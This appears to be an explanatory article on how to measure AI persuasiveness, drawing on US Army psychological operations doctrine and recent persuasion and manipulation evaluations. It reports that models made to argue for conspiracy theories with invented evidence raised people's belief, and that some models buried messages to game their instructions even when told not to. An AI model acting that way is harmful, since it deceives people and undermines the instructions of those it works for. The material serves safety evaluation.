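# Measuring how persuasive AI is: lessons from military psychological operations

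## What psychological operations are and how AI persuasion is tested

Measuring persuasion means finding out whether a message changed what people think or do, and by how much. Armed forces have worked on this for about eighty years, because they spend heavily on leaflets and broadcasts for people whose reactions they can seldom see. In the 2020s, companies that build large language models (AI systems that write and converse, such as ChatGPT and Claude) began testing how persuasive their models are, and government institutes and university researchers began testing them too.

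A military unit hopes that its message works. A safety tester wants to know how much a model could influence people, so that the developer can restrict it if the level of influence is worrying. Both find it difficult to tell whether a message caused a change, because people change their minds and habits for many other reasons.

### Psychological operations and their limits

Psychological operations, or PSYOP, are planned military communications that aim to influence the attitudes and behaviour of foreign audiences. The definition in the U.S. Army's *Psychological Operations Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* (2003) includes influencing emotions, motives and "objective reasoning", and ultimately the behaviour of governments, organisations, groups and individuals. The products are mostly ordinary media, such as posters, handbills, radio spots, loudspeaker announcements and conversations in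 a market. Their content ranges from surrender instructions to warnings about landmines. The Army's PSYOP career field supplies most of the people who do this work in the United States, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD Military Information Support Operations Workforce* (2024).

Psychological operations must target foreign audiences. Strict laws aim to keep military information operations away from Americans, according to Drew Lawrence's DefenseScoop article *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology* (2025). Those laws restrict whom the military may address, and a message that complies with them can still be false or harmful. Lawrence also mentions a Reuters investigation into a clandestine campaign, begun in 2020, that used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese-made COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines.

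Messages also need approval, often from senior officials. Under the U.S. Army's 2003 manual, the Secretary of Defense approves the overall plan and then normally lets the regional commander approve individual products. That commander can delegate the authority to a joint force commander, but no further without the Secretary's consent. The under secretary for policy, a senior Pentagon official, normally approves products with significant political implications. A sample order in the manual lets local commanders approve mine-awareness and checkpoint products, but only the commander of the whole task force can approve anything about elections.

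The name for psychological operations has changed more than the activity. In 2010 the Pentagon replaced "psychological operations" with "military information support operations" (MISO), hoping to shed the older term's bad associations. In 2017 the Army gave its units the old name back but kept the new one for the activity. Army Times' *The Army's psychological operations community is getting its name back* (2017) quoted a spokesman as saying that "PSYOP forces conduct MISO". On 2 December 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth restored PSYOP as the official term for the activity too. His memorandum, the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), took effect at once and set the end of fiscal year 2026 as the target for full implementation. Older statutes still use "MISO", and the two terms have the same legal meaning.

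### The seven phases, followed through one example

The U.S. Army's fullest account of its working procedure is *Tactical Psychological Operations Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* (2005), which divides the procedure into seven phases. The phases can overlap, so one set of messages may be going out while staff are still studying the audience for another. Suppose a unit abroad wants more first-time voters, aged 18 to 24, to vote in one town's election, whichever candidate they prefer.

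In the planning phase (Phase I), planners start with an objective, a short statement of a measurable change in behaviour. "Decrease criminal activity" passes the Army's test, but "Create a safe and secure environment" does not. For the town, we can use one of the manual's examples, "Increase participation in national democratic institutions." This objective has at least two supporting objectives, each naming a specific response wanted from an audience. One of the Army's examples is "TA votes", where TA stands for target audience, the specific group a message is meant to influence.

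In this same phase, before anyone drafts a poster, the planners write their measures of effectiveness as questions. Here the question might be "What share of registered 18-to-24-year-olds in the town voted?" They write the questions early because someone, often an intelligence unit with other work to do, has to collect the answers, and the first answer has to come in before the campaign starts to serve as a baseline.

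In **target audience analysis (Phase II)**, analysts describe the group, what might persuade it, how messages can reach it and what would show that they had an effect. They also narrow the group. For a campaign to encourage voting, "young people" is too broad because it includes 16-year-olds who cannot vote.

**Series development (Phase III).** A series is all the messages and actions directed at one audience to achieve one supporting objective. The turnout series might consist of posters giving the date and place of the vote, a radio announcement and conversations at the market. The Army plans in series because, by its own account, a single product has seldom changed behaviour. That makes sense for a campaign but complicates measurement, because if turnout rises it is hard to tell whether the posters or the radio announcement caused the increase.

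The U.S. Army's 2003 manual gives every product an eleven-character code, which helps a little by letting staff match feedback to the item that prompted it. A poster urging people to vote might carry the code XXB03fvPS01, which stands for country XX, objective B, supporting objective 03, audience "fv" and poster number 01.

In Phase IV, product development and design, designers make prototypes of the posters and scripts. Staff write the questionnaires for testing a message on people before its distribution (the pretest) and after it (the posttest).

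In **Phase V (approval)**, staff sections can comment on the series but cannot veto it. The commander or a representative decides whether to approve it. Because of its subject, the turnout series would probably need the task force commander's approval.

**Production, distribution and dissemination (Phase VI).** One translator translates the text into the local language and another translates it back into English, so that staff can compare the two English versions. The pretest follows, then printing, delivery and the posttest. If the series has stages, staff can also use the posttest to decide whether to start the next one. For example, telling people how easy voting is would achieve little while most of them still don't know the date.

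**Evaluation (Phase VII).** Staff now answer the questions from Phase I again. For example, turnout in the group might have risen from 42 percent at the last election to 46 percent at this one. Under doctrine, such figures are impact indicators, which are observed events taken as signs that a message worked or failed. Staff weigh them alongside "spontaneous events", which nobody planned, such as a bitterly contested mayoral race that could have brought out young voters even without the posters.

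This is the weak point of the procedure. The worked example of an evaluation in the U.S. Army's 2005 manual compares each audience with its own earlier figures, month by month, and looks for a correlation with the messages, but it includes no similar audience that did not receive them. In its 2003 manual, the Army warns that judging effectiveness "may take weeks or longer" because cause and effect in human behaviour are difficult to establish. But waiting does not show whether the messages or the mayoral race caused a rise from 42 to 46 percent.

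### Performance and effectiveness

Military assessors distinguish measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance counts what the sender did, such as giving out 500 handbills or airing 18 radio spots. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the audience changed as intended, which in the town means whether more of the young people voted. Performance figures are easy to collect because the sender already has them, and they can look impressive in a briefing even if the handbills influenced nobody.

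The distinction between measures of performance and measures of effectiveness is not always drawn in the same place. Under joint guidance, which applies to all the US armed services, a measure of performance should establish whether the audience was exposed to the message, not just count output, according to *Notes from Joint Publication 3-13 Information Operations* (2021), a reader's private summary. By that standard, 500 handbills left in a gutter would not count. According to the same notes, measures of effectiveness should be observable, quantifiable, precise and correlated with the progress of the operation. Voter turnout meets the first two criteria, at least where officials record who has voted.

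The U.S. Army's *Influence Process Activity* (2024), a technical manual on target audience analysis, objects to the joint doctrine term "MISO (military information support operations) objectives" because a unit that measures itself against such objectives learns only about its own performance. The manual prefers "psychological objectives", which are stated as changes in behaviour. The wording matters because a unit that defines its goal as delivering messages will succeed whenever it delivers them, even if no one's behaviour changes.

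### The manuals and their standing

American doctrine on psychological operations has gone through many editions, and the older ones are useful mainly as a record of what the Army once told its soldiers to do. The oldest edition relevant here is Field Manual (FM) 33-1 of 1979, which is long out of force. The 2003 manual quoted above, FM 3-05.301, replaced a 1994 predecessor and has itself been superseded. Its 2005 companion, FM 3-05.302, covers small units in the field. The Army describes both as guides, not regulations, so a unit that skipped a posttest departed from recommended practice but broke no rule. Joint publications rank above the Army's manuals. They include JP 3-53 on psychological operations and JP 3-13 on information operations, both since replaced.

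The newest documents are technical manuals in the TM 3-53 series. The U.S. Army split an earlier training text into separate volumes covering an overview, target audience analysis, planning, preparation, execution and assessment, so the material is no longer organised around the seven phases. It published the volume on audience analysis first, in 2022, because it judged that gap the most serious, and revised it in February 2024. At that date, the other volumes, including the one on assessment, had not yet been published. According to the Army's 2024 manual, assessment gets harder as more variables act on an audience, and soldiers must often rely on their judgement and decide with whatever information they have.

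### Three ways to test the persuasiveness of AI

Tests of AI persuasion fall into three families, which differ in who, if anyone, receives the message.

Experiments with people are the most direct way to test AI persuasion. Researchers recruit volunteers, usually online and for pay, and ask each one's opinion on an issue. They then randomly assign some to talk with a model instructed to argue for a position, and others to chat with it about an unrelated subject, read a text by a human writer, or receive nothing. Afterward, everyone gives their opinion again. Comparing the model with no message measures its whole effect, while comparing it with a human-written text shows whether it adds anything to what a competent writer could already do. These experiments are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical to run on volunteers.

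Tests with *simulated persuadees* avoid that constraint by using a second language model in place of the person being persuaded. The second model might be given a description of a 19-year-old who sees no point in voting, and the tested model then has ten turns of conversation to change that view. A tester can run thousands of such conversations overnight, including attempts at fraud that would be unethical with real people. The tester learns how often one model gets another to change its answer, but only data from people can show whether they would respond the same way.

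In tests that use *judge models*, the tested model writes an argument, and another model scores it for persuasiveness or picks the stronger of two. This method is the cheapest and the easiest to repeat with each new version of a model. It is also the furthest from a measure of effectiveness, because it involves no one whose opinion could change. The closest military equivalent is the review of a draft poster inside headquarters.

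AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these kinds of tests on their own models, partly to apply their safety frameworks, which are company rules that set precautions based on test results. University groups and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run them. Elections and fraud are among the main concerns. Some testers look specifically for manipulation, which is persuasion that works by deception or by exploiting weaknesses in reasoning.

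### Reading the numbers

An experiment can separate the effect of a reminder from that of the mayoral race, which the before-and-after comparison could not do. Suppose the town has 2,000 first-time voters, and a researcher has a computer pick 1,000 of them at random to receive a reminder. The other 1,000 receive none and form the control group, whose turnout shows what would have happened anyway. Random assignment leaves the choice to chance alone, so keen and indifferent voters are split roughly evenly between the two groups, and the mayoral race affects both groups alike.

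After the election, the researcher finds that 460 of the reminded voters (46 percent) turned out, compared with 420 (42 percent) in the control group. Subtracting one percentage from the other gives a difference of four percentage points. Dividing that difference by the control group's 42 percent gives a relative increase of about 9.5 percent. It helps to check which of the two figures a source is using.

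Two random groups would rarely vote at exactly the same rate even if the reminder did nothing. A confidence interval shows how much room to leave for such luck. For two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the usual 95 percent interval is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂].

In this example, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to +8.3 percentage points. If the researcher repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval includes zero, so the reminder may have had no effect. With 10,000 people in each group and the same turnout rates, the interval would run from only 2.6 to 5.4 points, and the researcher could be fairly confident that the effect was real.

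AI studies ask for opinions more often than they count votes, and they use different scales. Their results can be compared in standard deviations (SD), a measure of the typical spread of answers in a group. Suppose the researcher also asks everyone to rate the importance of voting from 0 to 100, and the answers have an SD of 25. If the reminded group averages 65 and the control group averages 60, the effect is five points, or 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the two groups still overlap by about 92 percent, so it would be hard to guess from one person's rating whether that person had received the reminder. The ratings also don't measure whether anyone voted.

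## Deciding what a persuasion test should measure

Before collecting any data, a tester has to decide whether to measure, for example, people's opinions of voting or their turnout. Army planners face the same decision when they turn a commander's broad aim into something an observer could count.

### From a broad aim to a countable response

Under the U.S. Army's 2003 manual, planners write each objective as a verb and an object, such as "Decrease violence in the AO" (the area of operations). An operation usually needs four to ten objectives. If planners can't find at least two supporting objectives for an objective, it is probably too narrow and needs rewriting. The violence objective has three supporting objectives: the audience refrains from attacking the task force, from interethnic violence and from criminal violence. It is useful to count these separately because attacks on soldiers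 might fall by half while killings between neighbours continue.

The desired response can also differ between audiences. In a fictional example from the U.S. Army's 2024 manual, the goal is to reduce sectarian violence by getting a militia's reserve fighters to desert and its senior leaders to order their subordinates to stop the attacks. A single "influence score" for the whole militia would not show which of these had happened.

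The 2024 manual also treats a supporting objective as too vague unless someone can count how often the behaviour occurs and the people collecting the information will know exactly what to look for. "TA votes in elections" passes, since a person either casts a ballot or doesn't. An objective such as "TA believes the force is beneficial" meets neither condition. One observer might look for friendly waves and another for fewer complaints, and neither would be counting beliefs. A questionnaire would produce a number, but people questioned by a foreign army have reasons to give favourable answers whatever they believe.

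Not all of the Army's own examples would pass. The 2003 manual lists "Decrease opponent's will to fight" as an objective. Planners could count surrenders instead, but soldiers may lose the will to fight long before they can surrender safely. The manual also allows a supporting objective to be a change in attitude.

The Army later came to prefer objectives stated as changes in behaviour because the military conducts these operations to change behaviour. Attitudes are still used as intermediate objectives, on a scale with six stages: awareness, understanding, attitude, preference, behaviour intention and behaviour achievement. Planners set a threshold for each stage, such as a certain number of people with a favourable attitude, and move to the next stage when the audience reaches it.

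These stages address a complaint in an article from ALSSA, a US military centre that develops doctrine shared by several services. The article argues that doctrine jumps from an unwanted behaviour to its opposite and ignores the steps between, which harms planning and assessment. In the turnout example, knowing the stage would help explain a failure, for instance by showing that young people meant to vote but had no transport. But a unit might report progress at an early stage as if it were success.

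The Army also separates a behaviour from its outcome. Fewer casualties from roadside bombs is an outcome, while fewer people planting bombs and more people reporting them are behaviours. Casualties might fall just because fewer vehicles used the road. A real change in behaviour can also be too small to matter. In the militia example, one tribe's fighters account for only 10 percent of the violence, so persuading all of them to stop would reduce it by at most a tenth.

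### What AI persuasion scores record

Most tests of AI persuasion measure the middle stages of the Army's scale. A change in opinion belongs to the attitude stage, and an answer to "How likely are you to share this?" belongs to the behaviour intention stage. Fewer tests reach the last stage by measuring whether real people donate money or sign a petition.

Some scores don't fit on the scale because they record what onlookers think of an argument. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates about the British government's role in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine systems built on language models. When crowdworkers compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, the AI systems took the top nine places. The researchers also ranked the debaters by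 formal rules, under which a speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. On that ranking, the AI systems fell substantially and the students were competitive. Neither ranking measures whether anyone's opinion changed.

### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

If persuasiveness were a single ability, different tests should rank models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, checked this by running nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Fable-5.1. They used the same model as the simulated persuadee in every test that needed one, and a second model as the judge, so that no tested model could benefit from a more gullible persuadee or a more lenient judge.

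| Test | What the tested model has to do | What the score records | Rank correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rational persuasion* | | | |
| Subjective Opinion | Argue for a social or political claim | Change in the persuadee's stated support | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify preferring one debate argument to another | How often a judge model prefers the text to one by GPT-4 | 0.65 |
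| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intention | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Rating by a model trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a resistant persuadee into a harmless request | Judge model's rating of the attempt | 0.50 |
| *Manipulation* | | | |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a secret word without noticing | Share of games won | 0.58 |
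| MakeMePay | Play a con artist asking for a donation | Dollars given, out of 100 | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | How often the persuadee gives the false answer | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Shift of the other two debaters towards it | Not calculated |

A tester can quickly sort these scores with the Army's two questions. MakeMePay and MakeMeSay count events that anyone could recognise in a transcript. In Benign Request, the persuadee's decision to accept or reject the request is also easy to count, but the score is based on a judge model's opinion of the attempt instead. Even when an event is easy to count, as when a model says a secret word, a safety tester still has to explain what it has to do with fraud or elections.

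The scores come in different units, so Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the order in which each test ranked the models. They used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *d* is the difference between a model's places in two rankings and *n* is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0.

The mean correlation between pairs of tests was 0.25, and the highest was only 0.73. With fifteen models, a correlation of 0.25 means that a model's ranks on two tests typically differ by about 5.3 places (root-mean-square), compared with about 6.1 if the rankings were random. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude-Fable-5.1 came first on two and last on another.

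Random noise explains little of this. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked by randomly splitting each test's items in half and measuring how well the halves agreed. Eight tests met the usual standard of 0.80. Mislead Debate reached only 0.74, apparently in large part because the shared set-up cut its messages short. The mean of 0.25 therefore excludes it, and including it gives 0.24. Correcting the eight reliable tests for noise raises their mean only to 0.29.

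Agreement between the tests was also weakest for the five frontier models, where safety testers need it most. The mean correlation was 0.00 for those models and 0.35 for the ten smaller ones, mostly because the smallest models scored poorly across the tests. Five models are very few to rank, but these results don't justify calling any of the five the most persuasive.

### Refusals and general capability

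Some of the disagreement comes from models that decline the task. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refused attempts as zero, the same as attempts that persuaded nobody. Excluding refused and empty attempts raised the mean correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that rise came from excluding Claude-Fable-5.1's results on MakeMeSay, where it refused every game. Nearly all the rest came from MakeMePay, where Claude-Fable-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused almost every time.

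These figures count only open refusals. In False Claim, GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64 percent of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim it was supposed to support. The fifteen models declined in one of these two ways in 12 to 84 percent of their paragraphs, and those that declined most tended to score lowest. When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that argued for the false claim, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 91 percent of the time, against a median of 63 percent. A reader of the original ranking could have mistaken one of the most effective writers of misinformation in the group for one of the least effective.

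Persuasion scores are also related to general capability, which Dementaviciute and colleagues measured with two standard benchmarks, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions. Subjective Opinion ranked the models almost exactly as the benchmarks did, so it may add little to what a developer already knows. More capable models scored lower on False Claim because they declined the task more often. Controlling for capability reduced the mean correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.15 and eliminated the 0.56 correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat.

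The five tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with each other (0.56). The three reliable tests of manipulation did not agree with each other (0.03) or with the rational tests (0.06). Claude-Fable-5.1 placed in the top two on four of the five rational tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight tests, so at least one was likely to show a clean division by luck. After they corrected for this, the division between rational persuasion and manipulation was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.39).

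Another limit is that the study adapted the tests to a shared set-up and didn't rerun any in its full original form. Nearly all the results also depend on one persuadee and one judge, although swapping in a different persuadee on two tests gave similar rankings (0.77 and 0.83). The finding that the tests disagree is much better supported than any explanation of why they do.

### Six settings for manipulation

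Tests might agree better if they all aim to measure manipulation, especially if one team designs them together. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. The models bargained over tokens, debated in front of a jury of other models, shared a village fund, sold products with known defects, rated job candidates and sorted a user's email. In most settings, the score measures how often or how far a model misled or exploited others, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

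When manipulation was expressly permitted, the mean rank correlation between the first five settings was 0.055. Four of the ten pairs of settings had negative correlations, and the model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least when selling. With only six models, each correlation is noisy. If the true value were zero, the standard error would be about 0.45, compared with 0.27 for fifteen models. These results therefore can't rule out some agreement between particular settings but, like the larger comparison, they don't support a general ranking of models by manipulativeness.

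Zaman and colleagues also varied the instructions, the incentives and how useful manipulation would be. When a model had to misrepresent facts, as in the sales and debate settings, the difficulty of the case mattered most, since a seller with a good product has little to hide. When the question was what the model itself would do, as in bargaining or the village fund, the instructions or the stakes mattered more. The statistical evidence for this division is modest (*p* = 0.106 in a test that allowed for the small number of settings), but the result in the email setting, which they added afterwards, matched their prediction. A tester who varied only the instructions in the sales setting would have seen little change and might have wrongly concluded that the model's behaviour was stable.

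### Ability, willingness and acting unasked

A low score can mean that a model can't persuade or that it won't. Dementaviciute and colleagues distinguish ability from willingness, and both from a model's tendency to persuade when nobody has asked it to. Ability, willingness and this tendency each need a separate test.

To measure **ability**, the tester has to remove whatever keeps the model from persuading as well as it can. A developer can do this by testing a version from before the final safety training. Outsiders seldom have access to such a version, so they may have to strip the safeguards from a released model or score only the attempts in which it complied. Scoring only those attempts could overstate the model's ability if it complies more often on easier topics.

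**Willingness** is the share of requests on which the released model makes a real attempt. It depends on how the request is worded. In the email setting of Zaman and colleagues, the model's instructions implied that messages on a certain topic would count against its performance. The score was the rate at which the model buried those messages minus the rate at which it buried others. With explicit permission to bury them, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.72 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored essentially zero. GPT-5.5 buried slightly more of the messages after a mild appeal to self-interest than after explicit permission, so the most permissive wording doesn't always produce the most manipulation.

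Persuasion that a model attempts **unasked** is the hardest of the three to test, and none of the nine automated tests measures it, because each tells the model to persuade. A tester would have to set an ordinary task, leave persuasion out of the instructions and look for it in the replies. Zaman and colleagues come closer with a version of each setting that neither forbids nor permits manipulation, though the task still gives the model something to gain. In their strictest version, which told the model never to let the topic affect how it handled a message, Llama 3.3 70B still scored 0.20. A developer would presumably treat such manipulation against instructions differently from manipulation on request.

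### One conversation, different instructions

Experiments with people show the same problem on a larger scale. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. Everyone a model had deceived learned of it afterwards and received a correction.

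The first study was close to a test of ability, because it used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The second study used the standard GPT-4o, with permission to lie. The model made a real attempt to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points. For this model, then, the safeguards made little difference, and testing willingness gave nearly the same result as testing ability.

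In the third study, Costello and colleagues added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory now raised belief in it by just 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. When the model promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were plainly false dropped from 23 to 6 percent. The model could still mislead by choosing true facts and leaving out their context.

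That 4.6-point average includes the about 15 percent of conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker result largely to this failure to comply. But even where the model argued as instructed, it had only 64 percent of the standard model's effect, or roughly 7.6 points. By that reckoning, weaker persuasion accounts for a little over four points of the shortfall and non-compliance for about three.

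The fourth study compared newer models with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1, but GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0. GPT-5.2 made a real attempt to promote the theory in only 21 percent of conversations and argued against it in most of the others. This is good news about GPT-5.2 as released, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how persuasive the model would be without its safeguards.

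The results also depended on which outcome was measured. In the fourth study, participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. The share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they talked with a model that argued against it. It rose by less than 9 points after Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 promoted the theory, and neither rise was statistically significant, although the same two models had shifted private belief by more than 20 points. On the Army's scale, the two models had a large effect on attitude and a small one on behaviour intention. The study did not observe behaviour itself, because having people spread the theories for real would have been unethical.

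The result also depends on when the test measures belief. In the first study, belief was 13.6 points above its starting level right after the promotional conversation, but 5.8 points below it after the correction.

### Writing the claim down

A headline about these experiments might read "GPT-4o can talk people into believing conspiracy theories." That sentence would not meet the Army's standard for a supporting objective, because it omits the model's instructions, who the people were, how and when their belief was measured, and what the comparison was. Costello and colleagues had no group that talked with the model about something unrelated. They compared people with their own earlier ratings, relying on previous experiments in which belief barely changed without a persuasive conversation.

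A usable claim names the model, its instructions, the audience, the outcome, the comparison and the time of measurement. For the second study, it could read:

When the standard version of GPT-4o was told to argue for a conspiracy theory and allowed to lie, it raised belief in that theory among American adults who had been unsure about it. Their average belief rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 11.9 points higher immediately after the conversation than before it (95 percent confidence interval 10.3 to 13.4). The model argued as instructed in 97 percent of these conversations.

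## Defining the audience

A persuasion result applies to the people who took part and, at best, to others like them. Costello and colleagues, for example, tested American adults who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The same models might do much worse with people who firmly reject the theory, or better with teenagers. Readers need a description of the participants to judge which other people a result might apply to.

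The worksheet that Army analysts fill in for target audience analysis is a good list of things to find out about the people in an experiment. Filling it in is most of the work. Analysts do the analysis to pick a group and design messages for it, which a safety tester has no reason to copy.

### Filling in the worksheet

The U.S. Army's 2003 manual analyzes an audience in ten steps and its 2024 manual uses eight, though the steps are largely the same. Each analysis covers one audience and one supporting objective. In an example from the 2003 manual, analysts study the students of Sarajevo University twice, once about voting in elections and once about using a national bank, because a student's reasons for not voting probably have little to do with their reasons for avoiding the bank.

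The analyst first divides the planners' broad list into narrower groups whose members live in similar circumstances and could all give the desired response. The 2024 manual also separates the people who would perform the behaviour (primary actors) from those who influence them (secondary actors). In the turnout example, the first-time voters are primary actors, and their parents and teachers are secondary actors.

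The analyst next lists **conditions**, the circumstances that affect the group's behaviour but that it can do little about. For an objective about voting, the analyst asks, "Why doesn't the TA [target audience] vote now?" The analyst numbers each condition and cites a source so that a reviewer can check it. The 2003 manual's checklist requires conditions to be facts, not opinion or analysis, but the manual's own sample worksheet, about factory workers in an invented country, breaks this rule. Alongside facts such as an 80 percent literacy rate, it lists the statement that rising crime is "directly related to a sense of desperation". The 2024 manual is more realistic and allows analysts to include logical assumptions if they label them as such.

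The analyst uses the conditions to infer the group's **needs**, which doctrine calls vulnerabilities, and sorts them into critical, short-term and long-term. Because the needs are inferred, they are already one step removed from the evidence. The Army suggests using Maslow's hierarchy, which ranks human needs starting with food and safety, as a guide, but cautions that it doesn't apply directly to every culture. The analyst then drafts **candidate arguments** that address the needs, and lists symbols that the group would recognise.

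Each argument gets a **susceptibility** rating from 1 to 10. A 10 means one or two exposures would sway the audience automatically, and a 4 or 5 means many exposures over a long period might still fail. In the 2003 manual's example, which concerns persuading new recruits to follow Army rules, an appeal to duty normally rated a 5 and a promise of extra privileges an 8. But two classes polled just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave duty a 9 and privileges a 5. If a rating can change that much in a few days, reports of experiments should include their dates.

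**Accessibility** concerns which media the group uses and whether its members pay attention to them and trust them. Analysts also rate each medium from 1 to 10, and the Army acknowledges that this rating is subjective.

The next entry in target audience analysis is **effectiveness**, which confusingly means whether the group can do what the message asks, whatever the quality of the message. The 2003 manual gives a 6 out of 10 to an audience that has the right to vote but lives far from the voting booths, often has no transport and sees voting as giving in to oppressors. In 2024 the Army renamed this entry "achievability" and shortened the scale to five points, plus a zero for "undetermined". The zero is an improvement because an analyst who knows too little about a group no longer has to invent a rating.

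Last come the **impact indicators**, each with its baseline figure.

### The turnout example on one page

Here is a short worksheet for the town's first-time voters. All the details are invented.

| Entry | What the analyst writes | Evidence or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting objective | Audience votes in the town's election | A decision by the planners |
| Group | Registered first-time voters aged 18 to 24, about 2,000 people | Evidence: electoral register |
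| Condition 1 | The last bus to the polling station leaves at 5 p.m. | Evidence: timetable |
| Condition 2 | 58 percent don't know the date of the vote | Evidence: random survey of 200, margin of about 7 points |
| Condition 3 | Many think that voting changes nothing | Assumption, because the survey didn't ask |
| Need | A reminder of the date and a way to get there | Judgement, inferred from conditions 1 and 2 |
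| Candidate argument | Voting is quick, and there is a bus | Judgement that this would matter to them; the bus is a fact |
| Susceptibility | 6 out of 10 | Judgement |
| Accessibility | 81 percent use one messaging app daily; rated 8 out of 10 | Evidence for the percentage, judgement for the rating |
| Effectiveness | 7 out of 10: all can legally vote, but some work past 5 p.m. | Evidence for the legal right, judgement for the rating |
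| Impact indicator | Turnout in the group, with a baseline of 42 percent | Evidence: official records |

The 2024 manual distinguishes between analysis, which examines facts, and evaluation, which is subjective and draws on the analyst's experience and intuition. The worksheet requires both. In one table, a susceptibility rating of 6 can look as objective as a turnout of 42 percent, although another analyst might have given an 8. It would help to have two analysts rate the group separately and to report both ratings.

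Evidence from political campaigns also gives good reason to doubt that experts can predict which argument will work. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 US campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents. They used the complete archive of one testing company, so unsuccessful tests were included. The advertisements varied in how well they persuaded, but common theories about persuasive advertising had only limited power to predict which would do best, and that power depended on the context. These campaigns were addressing their own country. Army analysts, who often do their first research far from the audience and with little or no access to it, would presumably find prediction harder still. A susceptibility rating is therefore best treated as a guess to be tested later.

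### Why a shared location is not enough

In its 2003 manual, the Army also compares types of audience. The best are organisations and associations that people join for a purpose, because the members share a goal and readily take in information from outside. Demographic categories can also work, and the narrower the better. For example, "blue-collar factory workers between the ages of 21 and 35" is fairly well defined. Families and circles of friends often make poor audiences because they are small and their members prefer information from each other. Persuading very powerful people could have an enormous effect, but it is hard to do. The last type is key communicators, such as teachers or town elders, whom others turn to for information and opinions.

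The Army has warned that aggregates, groups of people identified only by where they live, "rarely if ever" make a good audience. Residents of New York City, for example, pay the same city taxes, but their views of those taxes vary widely. The 2024 manual no longer has a separate class for aggregates and instead lists geographic area as one demographic trait among many.

Many AI persuasion studies recruit "US adults" from paid online panels. The Army would class US adults as an aggregate. They can still be suitable people to test, because the Army's warning about aggregates concerns choosing whom to address, while a safety tester may well want to know how far a model could shift opinion across a whole country. A narrow sample of factory workers would be worse for that question. The warning matters more for how the tester interprets the average result.

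In *Falling Short in Measures of Effectiveness*, Holzmann and O'Connell explain the problem from inside the PSYOP community. Doctrine recommends defining an audience to at least four levels of specificity, but units often define it broadly, partly because getting a separate series approved for every small group would take too long. If a unit then measures the whole population, opposite changes cancel out. Holzmann and O'Connell give the hypothetical example of a publicity campaign about women in combat units that moves Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, leaving the overall figure unchanged. They recommend keeping the series broad but measuring its effects in narrow groups.

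The same could happen in an AI experiment. If a model's argument for a policy raises support by eight points in half of the sample and lowers it by eight points in the other half, the average effect is zero. A careless reader would conclude that the model can't persuade anybody.

Measuring subgroups has a price, however. Suppose 1,000 people talk with the model, another 1,000 form the control group, and answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25. The 95 percent margin of error for the difference between the groups is

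1.96 × 25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 2.2 points.

For a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the sample, with 100 people on each side, the margin of error is about 6.9 points. An effect of five points would be clear in the whole sample but could easily go undetected in the subgroup. A tester who looks at twenty subgroups should also expect about one to show a statistically significant effect by chance, even if the model persuades nobody. It is better to choose a few subgroups in advance, such as people who already agree and people who disagree, and recruit enough of each.

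Panels also leave out people who don't have internet access, haven't signed up to take part in studies or won't talk to a chatbot for money. Researchers can weight the results to match the census on age and education, but that doesn't add people who would never join a panel. The range of countries is narrow too. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), earlier experiments with people concentrated on public policy and relied on samples from the US and UK.

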